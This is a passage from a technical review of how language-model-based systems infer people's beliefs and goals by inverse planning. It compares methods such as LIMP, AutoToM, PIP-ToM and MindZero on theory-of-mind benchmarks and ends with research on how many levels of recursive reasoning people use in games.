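The first fraction compares how well the hypotheses explain the latest action. The second compares how plausible the two beliefs are, given what the person has seen. The product covers all earlier actions, using BIP-ALM's estimates $\hat b$ of what the person believed at the time.

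If the question is about a belief, both answers assume the same goal, so the product equals 1 and the earlier actions cancel out. The earlier actions matter when the question is about a goal. In one scene, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table without picking it up, which makes it unlikely that she is looking for one.

Jin and colleagues use a language model to supply the policy, which they identify as the computational bottleneck. They fine-tuned two fairly small models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, on 1,000 simulated household episodes with known beliefs and goals, so the policy comes partly from simulated people. They note that the policy's probabilities are sometimes wrong because language models sometimes plan badly. The symbols also leave out spatial detail, such as which way someone is facing, that could show where they are going next.

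### Two people who can talk

Shi and colleagues extended this approach to pairs of people with LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning). LIMP represents everything in ordinary language, so it needs no hand-designed symbols or extra training. It has four steps:

1. Extract what each person did and said. Gemini 1.5 Pro does this for the video and GPT-4o for the text. GPT-4o then uses each source to fill gaps in the other. If the video shows someone grabbing an object that Gemini can't identify and the text mentions juice, GPT-4o can infer that the object was juice.
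2. Reconstruct the starting state. If Alice takes a carrot out of the fridge, it must have been there before. The reconstruction covers only objects relevant to what people do or say.
3. Turn each answer option into a hypothesis $H = (b,g,q)$: a belief, a social goal and a belief of goal, as in the example of Bob and the apple.
4. Estimate how likely each of the person's actions and utterances would be under each hypothesis, and multiply the results.

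For a person $i$ who interacts with $j$, the formula is

$$P(H \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(H)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_i^t \mid h^t,s^0,H)\;\pi(u_i^t \mid h^t,s^0,H),$$

where $s^0$ is the starting state, $a_i^t$ and $u_i^t$ are what $i$ does and says at time $t$, and $h^t$ is everything both people did and said before then.

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a person puts a potato in the fridge, walks towards the table and later tells another person that there is a potato in the fridge. Suppose GPT-4o gives the walk a probability of 0.6 whether the person is helping or hindering, and the remark a probability of 0.5 if the person is helping and 0.02 if the person is hindering. With equal priors, the probability of helping is then 0.96. The walk doesn't affect this result because it is equally likely under both hypotheses.

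### What LIMP leaves out of the interactive POMDP

In an interactive POMDP, $i$'s actions depend on what $i$ believes about $j$'s belief, which changes with everything $j$ might have observed. Shi and colleagues found this belief about a belief difficult to estimate explicitly. LIMP instead includes the shared history $h^t$ in the prompt and relies on the language model to account for what each person knows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can require a lot of computation for longer events.

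The shared history can also contain events that one of the people missed. Suppose Bob is in the bedroom when Alice moves the apple from the cabinet to the fridge. In an interactive POMDP, the move can't affect what Bob does until he observes something that depends on it. In LIMP, the move is in the prompt, and nothing in the formula stops it from affecting the probability of Bob's next action.

The hypothesis $H$ also stays the same throughout the episode, so if Sarah realises she has misread David, the language model has to infer from the history that her belief has changed.

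LIMP also stops at two levels. The person it makes inferences about is at level 1 and the other person is at level 0, so an observer who uses LIMP is at level 2. Two levels are enough to infer whether Sarah is helping David, given what she thinks he wants, but not to represent a case where she leaves the book alone because she thinks he suspects her of hindering him.

### Why it might be easier to generate a lie than to detect one

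Shi and colleagues argue that a language model is much better at producing a lie that fits a given belief and social goal than at recognising that someone has lied to hinder another person. In one of their questions, Michael asks where the beer is, and Jessica sends him to the fridge, although she knows there is none there. Asked directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that Jessica was helping, because she had answered Michael's question. LIMP only needs to estimate how likely a helper who knew the fridge had no beer would be to send Michael there.

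*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), calls these two approaches prompting and model-based inference. Shi and colleagues' argument favours the second, but only if the language model can handle the forward direction. When they replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, LIMP did badly on every kind of question that involved hindering.

LIMP uses a language model to estimate how likely a person was to make a particular remark, and a model that can write a convincing lie may still be unable to do this. Accurate estimates would not help if the record of events were wrong. In another scene, Sarah sends Michael to a bathroom cabinet that contains no wine. Gemini wrongly reported that he took wine from it, so LIMP reconstructed a starting state in which the wine was there and judged Sarah's misleading answer to be helpful.

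### Are the scores probabilities?

A planner's policy gives probabilities that sum to one over all the actions a person could take. A language model gives probabilities to sentences, so it splits the probability of one action among different wordings, such as "she walks to the table" and "she goes over to the table". This doesn't affect the comparison between hypotheses if it changes the action's likelihood by the same factor under each one, since only the ratios of the likelihoods matter. But a hypothesis that mentions the fridge might make any sentence about the fridge more likely, whether or not going there would serve the person's goal.

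Errors of this kind can compound. If a language model overrates one hypothesis relative to another by a factor of 1.2 at every step, the bias would produce odds of about 700 to 1 after 36 actions, the average for a full video in Jin and colleagues' collection.

Some later systems use verbal ratings instead. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) had the language model choose from six options, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and converted its choice into a number. They found that their method performed better and more stably this way than with the model's word probabilities. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, start from scores based on the probability of one of two possible replies. With either method, the scores for different actions don't have to sum to one. A language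 model could rate it 90 per cent likely that Mary goes to the table and also 90 per cent likely that she goes to the fridge.

Such scores may still rank the hypotheses correctly, which is enough to choose an answer. They are less suitable for a robot that has to decide whether it is sure enough to act. Liao and colleagues say their own final scores are not necessarily calibrated, so answers scored 0.9 may not be right nine times out of ten.

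The language model may also confuse what the person believes with what is true. Suppose the beer is on the coffee table, and the hypothesis is that Mary wants to help John but believes the beer is in the fridge. Under that hypothesis, she would send him to the fridge. If the language model relies on the true location instead, it will give that remark a low probability, and the observer may mistake a misinformed helper for a hinderer. Jin and colleagues saw a similar confusion when they questioned GPT-4 and its vision version directly. Both models tended to answer questions about false beliefs as though the person knew the truth. This doesn't show that GPT-4o makes the same mistake when it scores actions, but the prompt makes the mistake possible.

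### Combining a large model with a small one

Later methods each change a different part of this procedure. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, keep BIP-ALM's single-agent method but try to improve the policy. They argue that small models lack the general knowledge needed for long plans, while large ones are not adapted to the task. Their solution is to train only a small model and apply the resulting change to a large one:

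$$\bar\pi(a \mid s,g,b) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a \mid s,g,b)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{small, trained}}(a \mid s,g,b)}{\pi_{\text{small, untrained}}(a \mid s,g,b)}$$

Suppose a person can open either the fridge or the cabinet. The large model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training has raised the small model's probability for the fridge from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowered its probability for the cabinet from 0.6 to 0.2. The method therefore doubles the large model's probability for the fridge and divides its probability for the cabinet by three, which gives 0.86 and 0.14 after rescaling so that they sum to 1.

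The small model first learns to predict the actions in simulated episodes, then learns to prefer concise, successful actions to failed or long-winded ones. This second stage could be a drawback for an observer, since people with false beliefs often do things that fail.

Zhang and colleagues include an error term for the language model's policy in their equations. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the combined model stays close to a large model trained directly. The proof does not cover how closely either model matches human behavior.

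### Choosing the variables

BIP-ALM and LIMP each use a fixed set of mental variables, whereas *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) selects them for each question. A language model suggests a minimal set of variables and a few possible values for each. It then estimates every conditional probability in the resulting probabilistic model, such as how likely the person was to see something from where they stood. AutoToM discards values that seem very unlikely and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

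To decide whether a model $M$ is good enough, AutoToM calculates

$$U(M) = -\text{entropy of the answer} - 0.02 \times \text{number of hidden variables}.$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 for an answer that is certain and 0.693 for two equally likely answers. AutoToM accepts the model if $U$ is above −0.693. Otherwise, it adds whichever variable raises $U$ most, and if that is not enough, it looks at an earlier time step.

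In one example, a florist named Kavya sees that her roses are fresh. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to make a bouquet with them. AutoToM has to infer whether she thinks the roses are still fresh. Its first model covers what she observed and what she believes, but does not use her action, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. With these two hidden variables, $U$ is −0.733, which is too low, so AutoToM adds her goal and uses her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged roses, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97, and $U$ rises to −0.195.

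This procedure favours models that give confident answers, whether or not those answers are right. With two possible answers and two hidden variables, AutoToM accepts any answer to which it assigns a probability above about 64 per cent. A model that leaves out an important variable can pass this test, and Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes fails to recognise a relevant variable. They also found that the language model's estimates could be inaccurate when several hypotheses were similar.

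Unlike LIMP, AutoToM can handle any number of levels. To go down a level, it draws one state from the agent's belief and treats that state as the world the agent imagines the other person is in. If Sarah thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the book is on the desk, AutoToM puts it either on the desk or somewhere else, so the next level leaves out her uncertainty. This is like running an interactive particle filter with a single particle.

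### Tracking hypotheses written in words

The systems so far mainly answer questions about a particular moment. Kim and colleagues use a method called thought-tracing to follow a person's mental state through a whole story, without needing a question or answer options. A language model splits the story into events and the person's actions, and infers what the person perceived. It then writes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking. After each event, the method repeats much the same steps as a particle filter:

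1. Rewrite each hypothesis to take account of what has just happened.
2. Weight it by how likely the person's action would be if it were true, using the six verbal ratings.
3. If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, draw four new ones in proportion to their weights.
4. If the hypotheses have become too similar in wording, paraphrase them.

The language model then summarises the weighted hypotheses in words. In one example, David searches the cabinets for an object and then opens the stove. According to the summary, he thought the object might be in the stove but saw that it was not.

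However, the language model is already given the latest action when it rewrites the hypotheses, so weighting them by the probability of that action counts the action twice. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the action has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. The probability of the first should rise to 0.75. If the language model already writes the first hypothesis three times out of four because of the action, weighting raises its probability to 0.9. A full calculation would correct for how likely the language model was to write each hypothesis. Kim and colleagues leave out this correction for simplicity, because most commercial language models do not provide the probabilities it requires.

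Paraphrasing is also weaker than the corresponding step in standard methods. That step can change what a hypothesis claims, whereas paraphrasing only rewords it, so four paraphrases of a wrong hypothesis would not recover the right one.

### Separating what each person knows

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps each person's knowledge separate by explicitly constructing their view of the events. Its system, RecToM, first turns a story into a list of the facts that hold after each event. It then constructs the first person's perspective by removing the facts that person could not have observed. The person keeps their previous belief about anything removed until they see or hear something that changes it. RecToM constructs the second person's perspective from the first person's instead of from the full story, and continues this way for any number of people.

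Suppose Alice and Bob are in the kitchen with an apple in the cabinet. Alice leaves, and Bob moves the apple to the fridge. From Alice's perspective, the apple is still in the cabinet and Bob can see it there. RecToM therefore infers that Alice thinks Bob thinks it is in the cabinet, although Bob knows it is in the fridge. Constructing Bob's perspective within Alice's reduces the question about nested beliefs to a simple question about where the apple is.

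A language model interprets the story and infers who could observe what, while fixed rules handle lasting changes such as an object's new location. Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting beliefs satisfy KD45, a standard logic of belief. Among other things, this means a person's beliefs do not contradict each other, and a person who believes something also believes that they believe it. The proof does not guarantee that the language model correctly infers who saw what.

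RecToM constructs beliefs about beliefs, which LIMP leaves to the language model. But it only infers what people believe from what they observe. It doesn't evaluate which goals would make an action likely, so it can't infer whether Bob moved the apple to help Alice or to hinder her. It also has no probabilities, so it can't represent Alice suspecting that Bob has moved the apple.

PIP-ToM, the system developed by Liao and colleagues, keeps the inference from actions but restricts the evidence that can affect it. An event may change a score only if the relevant person had access to it, its source is appropriate, and it bears on the mental state in question. In their example, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, but he looks and finds nothing. PIP-ToM records her remark in Kevin's evidence as something she told him, not as a fact about the magazine. His failed search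 becomes part of her evidence only if she could have known about it. The failed search counts against the magazine being in the cabinet, whereas a cabinet he never opened would not be evidence either way.

PIP-ToM then multiplies the score from an existing inference system by a factor $\Phi$:

$$L = \min(1,\; L_{\text{base}} \times \Phi)$$

The factor is greater than 1 if the evidence supports the hypothesis, less than 1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 1 if the evidence is missing or unclear. For example, a factor of 1.5 would raise a score of 0.6 to 0.9, but it would raise scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both to the maximum of 1, erasing the difference between them. The original score may also already reflect the same evidence, which would then count twice. Liao and colleagues describe the factors as heuristic adjustments, not probabilities.

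### Training a model to propose the explanations

All of these systems call a language model repeatedly for each inference, which is too slow for a robot that has to help while someone is still setting the table. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move most of this work into training. Their model watches a person's actions and writes several hypotheses $m_i$ about what the person wants or believes, each with a weight $w_i$. Nobody has to label the correct answer, because the reward depends on how well the hypotheses explain the actions:

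$$R = \sum_i w_i \log\big(P(\text{actions} \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big) - \sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

The first part favors hypotheses that are plausible beforehand and make the observed actions likely. The second part is the entropy of the weights, which discourages concentrating them on one hypothesis too early.

Suppose the model proposes two hypotheses, for which the likelihood times the prior is 0.6 and 0.2. Putting all the weight on the first gives a reward of −0.51, and equal weights give −0.37. The highest possible reward is −0.22, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which are the probabilities Bayes' rule would give if these were the only two hypotheses. Adding another good explanation would raise the reward further, but so would listing the same explanation twice in different words, unless the training procedure removes duplicates.

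After training, the model produces its hypotheses and weights in a single pass. In the household example, when a person picks up a second plate, it becomes more likely that they are setting the table for two, and the helper can start to fetch what is missing. In a simpler grid world, Zhang and colleagues use a conventional planner during training to calculate the likelihood of the actions, so the model replaces the planner only after training. In the household setting, another language model supplies these likelihoods during training, and the trained model may also learn that model's errors.

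## How accurate are these systems, and what do the tests measure?

Most tests of these systems consist of multiple-choice questions about simulated people. MuMA-ToM, which includes the scene with Sarah and David, has 225 interactions between two people in a household and 900 questions with three options each. The questions are split evenly among three topics: what someone believes about the physical world, what their social goal is, and what they think the other person's goal is.

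Behaviour often fits several combinations of these variables, so each question includes assumptions about the variables it doesn't test. In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is, she sends him to the coffee table, and he finds the beer there. The solver is told to assume that Mary was trying to hinder John, and has to say where she was least likely to believe the beer was. The answer is the coffee table, because someone trying to hinder him would send him somewhere she thought had no beer. In questions about social goals, the solver is instead told what the speaker knew and has to say whether she was helping, hindering or indifferent.

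For belief of goal, the assumption is part of each option. In the scene with the book, the options are that Sarah moved it:

- to help David, thinking he wanted it on the desk;
- to hinder him, thinking he wanted it on the coffee table;
- to help him, thinking he wanted it on the coffee table.

Only the third option makes sense. The other sensible explanation, that she thought he wanted it on the desk and moved it to hinder him, is not listed, so the solver only has to reject incoherent explanations and never has to weigh two coherent ones.

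Shi and colleagues made the scenes in VirtualHome, a household simulator. They used GOMA, the system for deciding what is worth saying, to generate the simulated people's actions and remarks. Part of each event appears only in the text and the rest only in a video, so the solver has to combine the two.

### Scores on MuMA-ToM

When Shi and colleagues introduced the test, they asked 18 people to answer a sample of 90 questions, with three people answering each question. On average, people answered 93.5 per cent correctly. LIMP scored 76.6 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best language model without any added method, scored 56.4 per cent. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

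Two further experiments help explain LIMP's advantage. GPT-4o scored 50.6 per cent from video frames and only 53.2 per cent when given the true list of actions, so misreading the video was not its main problem. LIMP without its inverse-planning step scored 55.3 per cent. Plain models could usually answer belief questions if they had to assume that the person was helping, but consistently struggled if the person was hindering. Prompting them to reason step by step did not help.

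These results are now mostly of historical interest. The table compares them with scores that Liao and colleagues published in October 2026.

| Solver | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
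| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

GPT-5.4 on its own now scores well above LIMP, but Liao and colleagues gave it a written record of the events instead of the video, so its task was easier than that of the models in the original study. In their tests, the score for a GPT model on its own rose 22 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better.

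PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher than the average person, but the difference is too small to mean much. The human average comes from only 270 answers to a tenth of the questions, and the majority answer among the three people was right on 98.9 per cent of those questions. People were also better than PIP-ToM at inferring social goals.

Some of PIP-ToM's accuracy comes from rules written for particular types of question, such as one for how to treat a remark when the question is about the speaker's social goal. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of mental state may need new rules. The exact strength of the adjustments these rules make matters less, since making them all weaker or stronger by a quarter (in the exponent) changed the total score by less than 1.5 points.

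Inverse planning can also lower a weak model's accuracy. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, AutoToM scored 37.8 per cent on MuMA-ToM, while the same model scored 48.3 per cent when prompted directly. AutoToM relies on the language model for every probability, so poor estimates can make its answers wrong. PIP-ToM reached 85.1 per cent with the same model.

### Beliefs are easier than goals

GPT-5.4 answers 98 per cent of the belief questions correctly on MMToM-QA, the earlier test about one person searching a home. It answers only about 50 per cent of the goal questions correctly, the score expected from guessing between the two options. PIP-ToM raises GPT-5.4's goal score to 91.3 per cent and its overall score from 73.8 to 95.5 per cent.

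A score near 50 per cent does not have to mean that a model is guessing. Liao and colleagues break down the results for another recent model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, which scored 57 per cent on the goal questions overall:

| What the goal question involves | Gemini-3.5-Flash | With PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| A true belief | 66.7 | 96.0 |
| A false belief | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| A belief that has just changed | 2.7 | 98.7 |
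| The person's future actions | 68.0 | 81.3 |

In the third row, the model answered only 2 of 75 questions correctly. Reversing all its answers would have given a score of 97 per cent, so the model must have used relevant information but matched it to the wrong answers.

An example from another paper suggests how this can happen. Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and doesn't take them. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. Inverse planning gives the opposite answer, for the same reason that Emily probably wasn't looking for the wine glass she walked past.

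Zhang and colleagues tested several other models on MMToM-QA for their MindZero paper. GPT-5.2 scored 65.0 per cent, or 73.5 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Gemini-3-Flash scored 67.2 per cent and the larger Gemini-3-Pro only 60.8 per cent. AutoToM raised GPT-5.2 to 76.5 per cent and Gemini-3-Flash to 80.2 per cent. Explicit inference therefore still helped these models, although GPT-5.2 scored only 3 points higher with it than when the model reasoned before answering.

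MindZero's training helped small models much more. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters, from 34.8 to 77.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues made the training data by turning MMToM-QA's own training episodes into two-option questions like those in the test, so the model may have learned some patterns that only work on that test.

### Why the same model has different scores

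The Karen example comes from Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, who report quite different scores for GPT-4o:

| Source of the GPT-4o score | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 50.6 | – |
| Liao and colleagues | 63.6 | 44.0 |
| Yi and colleagues | 41.8 | 61.4 |

Some of the differences come from how the tests were run and scored. Shi and colleagues showed GPT-4o one video frame in every 20, while Liao and colleagues describe their input as a written record. Yi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step. Yi and colleagues' average for MMToM-QA gives equal weight to each of the seven question subtypes, as if they had used a balanced sample. The full test has more questions in each belief subtype than in each goal subtype, and with those weights GPT-4o's average would be 64.4 instead of 61.4.

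None of this explains why GPT-4o scores higher on MuMA-ToM than on MMToM-QA in one paper but lower in the other. The two papers also report different human scores for MMToM-QA, 93.0 and 82.5 per cent, without explaining the difference. The lower score might come from people who were given only the text.

Some researchers change the test, so it is safer to compare methods within one paper than to rank scores from several. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses results from a version of MMToM-QA that had no video and used letters for objects and locations, because some of the original ones violated common sense. Removing the names also removes clues about where people usually keep things.

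### Do the tests mostly measure state tracking?

Yi and colleagues argue that models make most of their mistakes on these tests because they lose track of events, and comparatively few because they reason poorly about minds. To test this, they built PDDL-Mind, a system in which a program tracks the events. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that describes each action by what must be true before it and what changes afterwards.

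GPT-4o first translates the starting situation and the events into this language, which allows only seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. A program carries out the actions in order, skipping any that are impossible, and records the state after each. GPT-4o then reads this record and answers the question. The system never compares how likely the behaviour would be under different hypotheses.

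| What GPT-4o has when it answers | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|
| The original description | 41.8 | 61.4 |
| The translated events | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| The program's record of states | 88.8 | 88.3 |

The translated events alone were enough to beat LIMP on MuMA-ToM, and the program's record added another 9 points. Liao and colleagues report a total of 88.0 per cent for the full system, which matches the average of its three category scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved in a similar way, from 58.6 to 88.6 per cent on MuMA-ToM and from 69.4 to 90.9 per cent on MMToM-QA.

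This is strong evidence that a high score doesn't require explicit inverse planning, but weaker evidence that the questions don't require theory of mind. PDDL-Mind's record includes what each person has seen and heard, and working that out is much of what it takes to infer a belief. GPT-4o also had to infer goals from the record, and answered 92 per cent of the social-goal questions correctly.

Yi and colleagues then inspected 40 of the questions that PDDL-Mind got wrong, 20 from each test. In 13 cases, the record was wrong or incomplete. For example, GPT-4o labelled a kitchen cabinet as a location instead of an object, so the program rejected the action of opening it and the rest of the search was missing from the record. In the other 27 cases, including Karen's, the record was correct, but GPT-4o reasoned incorrectly about beliefs or about what would have happened otherwise.

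Some of the test questions are hard because of the reasoning they require. But PDDL-Mind gets only about 12 per cent of all questions wrong, and reasoning errors account for two thirds of those, or about 8 per cent of all questions. Reasoning errors should also make up a larger share of the mistakes once a program has prevented many of the other kinds.

Other experiments suggest that tracking is only part of the difficulty. Shi and colleagues found that the true list of actions hardly helped GPT-4o, although a bare list contains less than PDDL-Mind's record. Liao and colleagues removed two parts of PIP-ToM in turn, using GPT-4o:

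| Version of PIP-ToM | Social goal (MuMA-ToM) | Belief of goal (MuMA-ToM) | Goal (MMToM-QA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.3 | 96.7 | 90.3 |
| Without separate evidence for each person | 84.7 | 87.7 | 76.0 |
| Without rules for what the evidence supports | 67.7 | 86.3 | 70.5 |

On the social-goal questions, working out what a remark implied about the speaker's motives made a large difference, but tracking what each person knew made no real difference, probably because those questions already state what the speaker knew. Both parts mattered for the other two kinds of question.

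Yi and colleagues propose running new tests through a system like PDDL-Mind. If the system answers nearly every question correctly, the test mostly measures parsing and tracking. The questions the system gets wrong are better candidates for a test of reasoning about minds.

### What happens when someone misses an event

A high average score can hide whether a system bases its answers on what the person knew. Liao and colleagues checked this with 50 short scenarios. In each one, a person sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two other places, either with or without the person seeing it move. This gives four versions of each scenario. For each version, they asked where the object was and where the person thought it was.

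All the systems used GPT-4o and received the same complete list of events.

| System | Real location | Person's belief | All four beliefs in a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 57 | 6 |
| AutoToM | 99 | 57.5 | 18 |
| PIP-ToM without separate evidence for each person | 100 | 61 | 12 |
| PIP-ToM | 100 | 98.5 | 96 |

A system that always gave the real location would be right about the person's belief half the time, so 57 per cent is poor. The last column is the strictest measure, because a system scores only if it changes its answer when the person sees the move and keeps it the same when they don't.

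Separate evidence helped almost exclusively in the versions where the person missed the move, raising belief accuracy there from 22 to 99 per cent. The reduced version made 78 errors on those questions, and each time it gave the object's real location as the person's belief. It was always right when the person saw the move. GPT-4o on its own erred less consistently, and it answered both of the visible versions correctly in only 42 per cent of scenarios.

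The jump from 22 to 99 per cent comes from comparing PIP-ToM with a version of itself that lacks one part, so it measures the effect of that part, not PIP-ToM's advantage over the best alternative. The scenarios are also simple. Each is about one person's belief about one object, and the event record already contains the information needed to work out who saw the move.

Mistaking the facts for someone's belief is also a less common error on the original tests. Liao and colleagues examined 121 questions that PIP-ToM answered correctly with separate evidence and incorrectly without it. Only 22 of the wrong answers simply matched a fact that the person did not know. Such facts affected another 54 less directly, for example by changing how the system interpreted someone's earlier action.

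### Tests with deeper nesting

MuMA-ToM never requires more than two levels of reasoning. Hi-ToM uses written stories in which several people enter and leave rooms, move objects and talk, sometimes to deceive each other. Its questions range from level 0, such as where an apple is, to level 4, such as where Alice thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the apple is.

Lei and colleagues used 400 Hi-ToM questions, 80 at each level, and each question had 15 answer options. The two plain models below reasoned step by step before answering.

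| Level | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-Flash | RecToM with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 88.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 85.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 100 |
| All | 77.8 | 92.3 | 100 |

RecToM, which builds each person's view inside the previous person's, answered every question correctly with GPT-5.4. It used about 11 times as many tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) as step-by-step reasoning alone. Its rules for who can observe an event come from the task description, so the perfect score applies to stories where those rules are known.

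Liao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on Hi-ToM using only the questions from the 200 shortest stories, and removed answer options that did not appear in the story, which makes the test easier. GPT-5.4 scored 87 per cent without any added method and 95.5 per cent with PIP-ToM.

Oddly, GPT-5.4 did better at level 4 than at level 2. One reason may be that most of the deeper questions can be answered without working through every level. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) examined whether each level in a question changes the answer. Suppose Alice and Bob see all the same events together, and both know it. Alice will then think Bob believes the same thing about the apple as she does, so a question about what she thinks he believes needs only one level.

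By this standard, only 2.5 per cent of Hi-ToM's level-4 questions need all four levels, and the average level-4 question needs about two. Even at level 2, only 40 per cent of questions need both levels. A solver can also answer correctly without working through every level, because in 85 per cent of the level-4 questions the correct answer is the object's real final location or the answer to a question with fewer levels. Hi-ToM therefore tests whether a system can follow a long chain of names, but it provides little evidence about whether the system can reason four levels deep.

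### What multiple-choice scores leave out

*MindPower* (2025) notes that MuMA-ToM and MMToM-QA both come from the same simulator, VirtualHome. Shi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the simulated activities resemble real ones, but say that tests with videos of real people would be valuable. The simulated people follow a planner, so their behaviour may suit methods that assume planning. Real people also forget things, get distracted and act out of habit.

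The tests also cover a narrow range of social situations. MuMA-ToM has two people who help each other, hinder each other or act independently. A third person would give the solver more relationships to consider, and someone might help one person in order to hinder another.

With fixed options, a system doesn't have to come up with the right hypothesis itself. Only its top answer counts, so it gets the same mark whether it gives the correct option a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether the probabilities are calibrated, and none of the scores above measures this.

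Zhang and colleagues tested how well MindZero answers questions and how much it helps a person finish a task. They measured the speed-up, which is the extra time a person needs when working alone, as a percentage of the time needed with MindZero. Of the three versions they trained, the one based on Llama-3.2-3B had the highest score on MMToM-QA but gave a speed-up of only 4.3 per cent in household tasks. The version based on Qwen3-4B had the lowest score, 72.7 per cent, and the largest speed-up, 19.1 per cent. The Llama version's speed-up was smaller partly because it first had to learn the required format from poor-quality examples.

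In a simpler grid world, Gemini-3-Flash answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly but did not speed up the task. Its guess about the person's goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and picked nothing up before the task ended.

Keeping several hypotheses open was important. The Qwen model's speed-up fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent when Zhang and colleagues trained it to propose only one hypothesis. The speed-up fell to 5.2 per cent when they kept several hypotheses but removed the reward for spreading probability among them. A multiple-choice question might not reveal either problem.

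*EnactToM* (2026) also compares answering questions about beliefs with acting on them. Performance on one is not always a good guide to performance on the other. On the paper's hard cooperative tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 45.5 per cent on the questions but only 3 per cent on the tasks themselves, though both scores were a little over 20 per cent on the standard cooperative tasks.

Zhang and colleagues asked 12 students to do four household tasks in the simulator, alone and with different helpers. The speed-up was 2.6 per cent with the untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7 per cent with MindZero and 23.4 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and the study had too few participants and tasks to show which is better. MindZero's speed-up was about the same as it had been with simulated people.

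## How many levels of recursion do people use?

LIMP, GOMA and most of the other systems described so far fix in advance how many levels of recursion people use. A researcher can instead treat a person's level as a hidden variable in an interactive POMDP and infer it from the person's actions. Experiments on this question mostly use games, because the rules determine what each player can do and what every outcome is worth. The results usually fit levels 1 to 3, but the level varies with the game and the opponent.

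### Inferring a level from a choice

Suppose Alice and Bob share ten points in a game with four stops. They start at A, where Alice can end the game by staying or move to B. Bob can then stay at B or move to C, where Alice makes the last choice, between C and D.

| The game ends at | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 2 |

A level-0 Bob compares only B and C, so he moves to C to get 8 points instead of 7. A level-1 Bob realises that Alice would then go to D and leave him with 2, so he stays at B. A level-1 Alice expects a level-0 Bob, so she moves to B in order to reach D and get 8 points. A level-2 Alice expects a level-1 Bob, so she stays at A to get 5 points instead of the 3 she would get at B.

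Under the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 0.5$, a level-1 Alice stays at A with probability 0.18. A level-2 Alice stays with probability 0.73, and so does a level-0 Alice, who compares only A and B, so Alice's choice can't distinguish level 0 from level 2. If the three levels start out equally likely and Alice stays, levels 0 and 2 each end up with a probability of 0.44, and level 1 with 0.11. The same problem arises in every four-stop game with a fixed total in which levels 1 and 2 lead to different choices. An experimenter can distinguish levels 0 and 2 by also asking Alice what she thinks Bob will do.

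A full analysis covers many rounds and more hidden variables, such as what the player cares about and how many rounds ahead they plan. The researcher usually reports the combination of values for the hidden variables that makes the player's whole series of choices most likely.

### Do people stop at level 1?

Psychologists had generally found that people do not reason beyond a single level. Experiments by Goodie, Doshi and Young suggested that this limit depends on the game. They used sequential games in which the players' points add up to a fixed total, as in the example. These are simpler than games in which players can gain or lose together, because one player's points determine the other's.

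*Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning* (2012) compares the two kinds of game. When the players' total payoff could vary, people played at level 1 or 2, more often level 1. When it was fixed, most people expected a level-1 opponent and so played at level 2.

In *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012) analysed longer games, which can also reveal level 3 reasoning. Participants believed they were playing a person, but the opponent followed a level 0, 1 or 2 strategy, with a different group facing each type. Participants also said what they expected the opponent to do.

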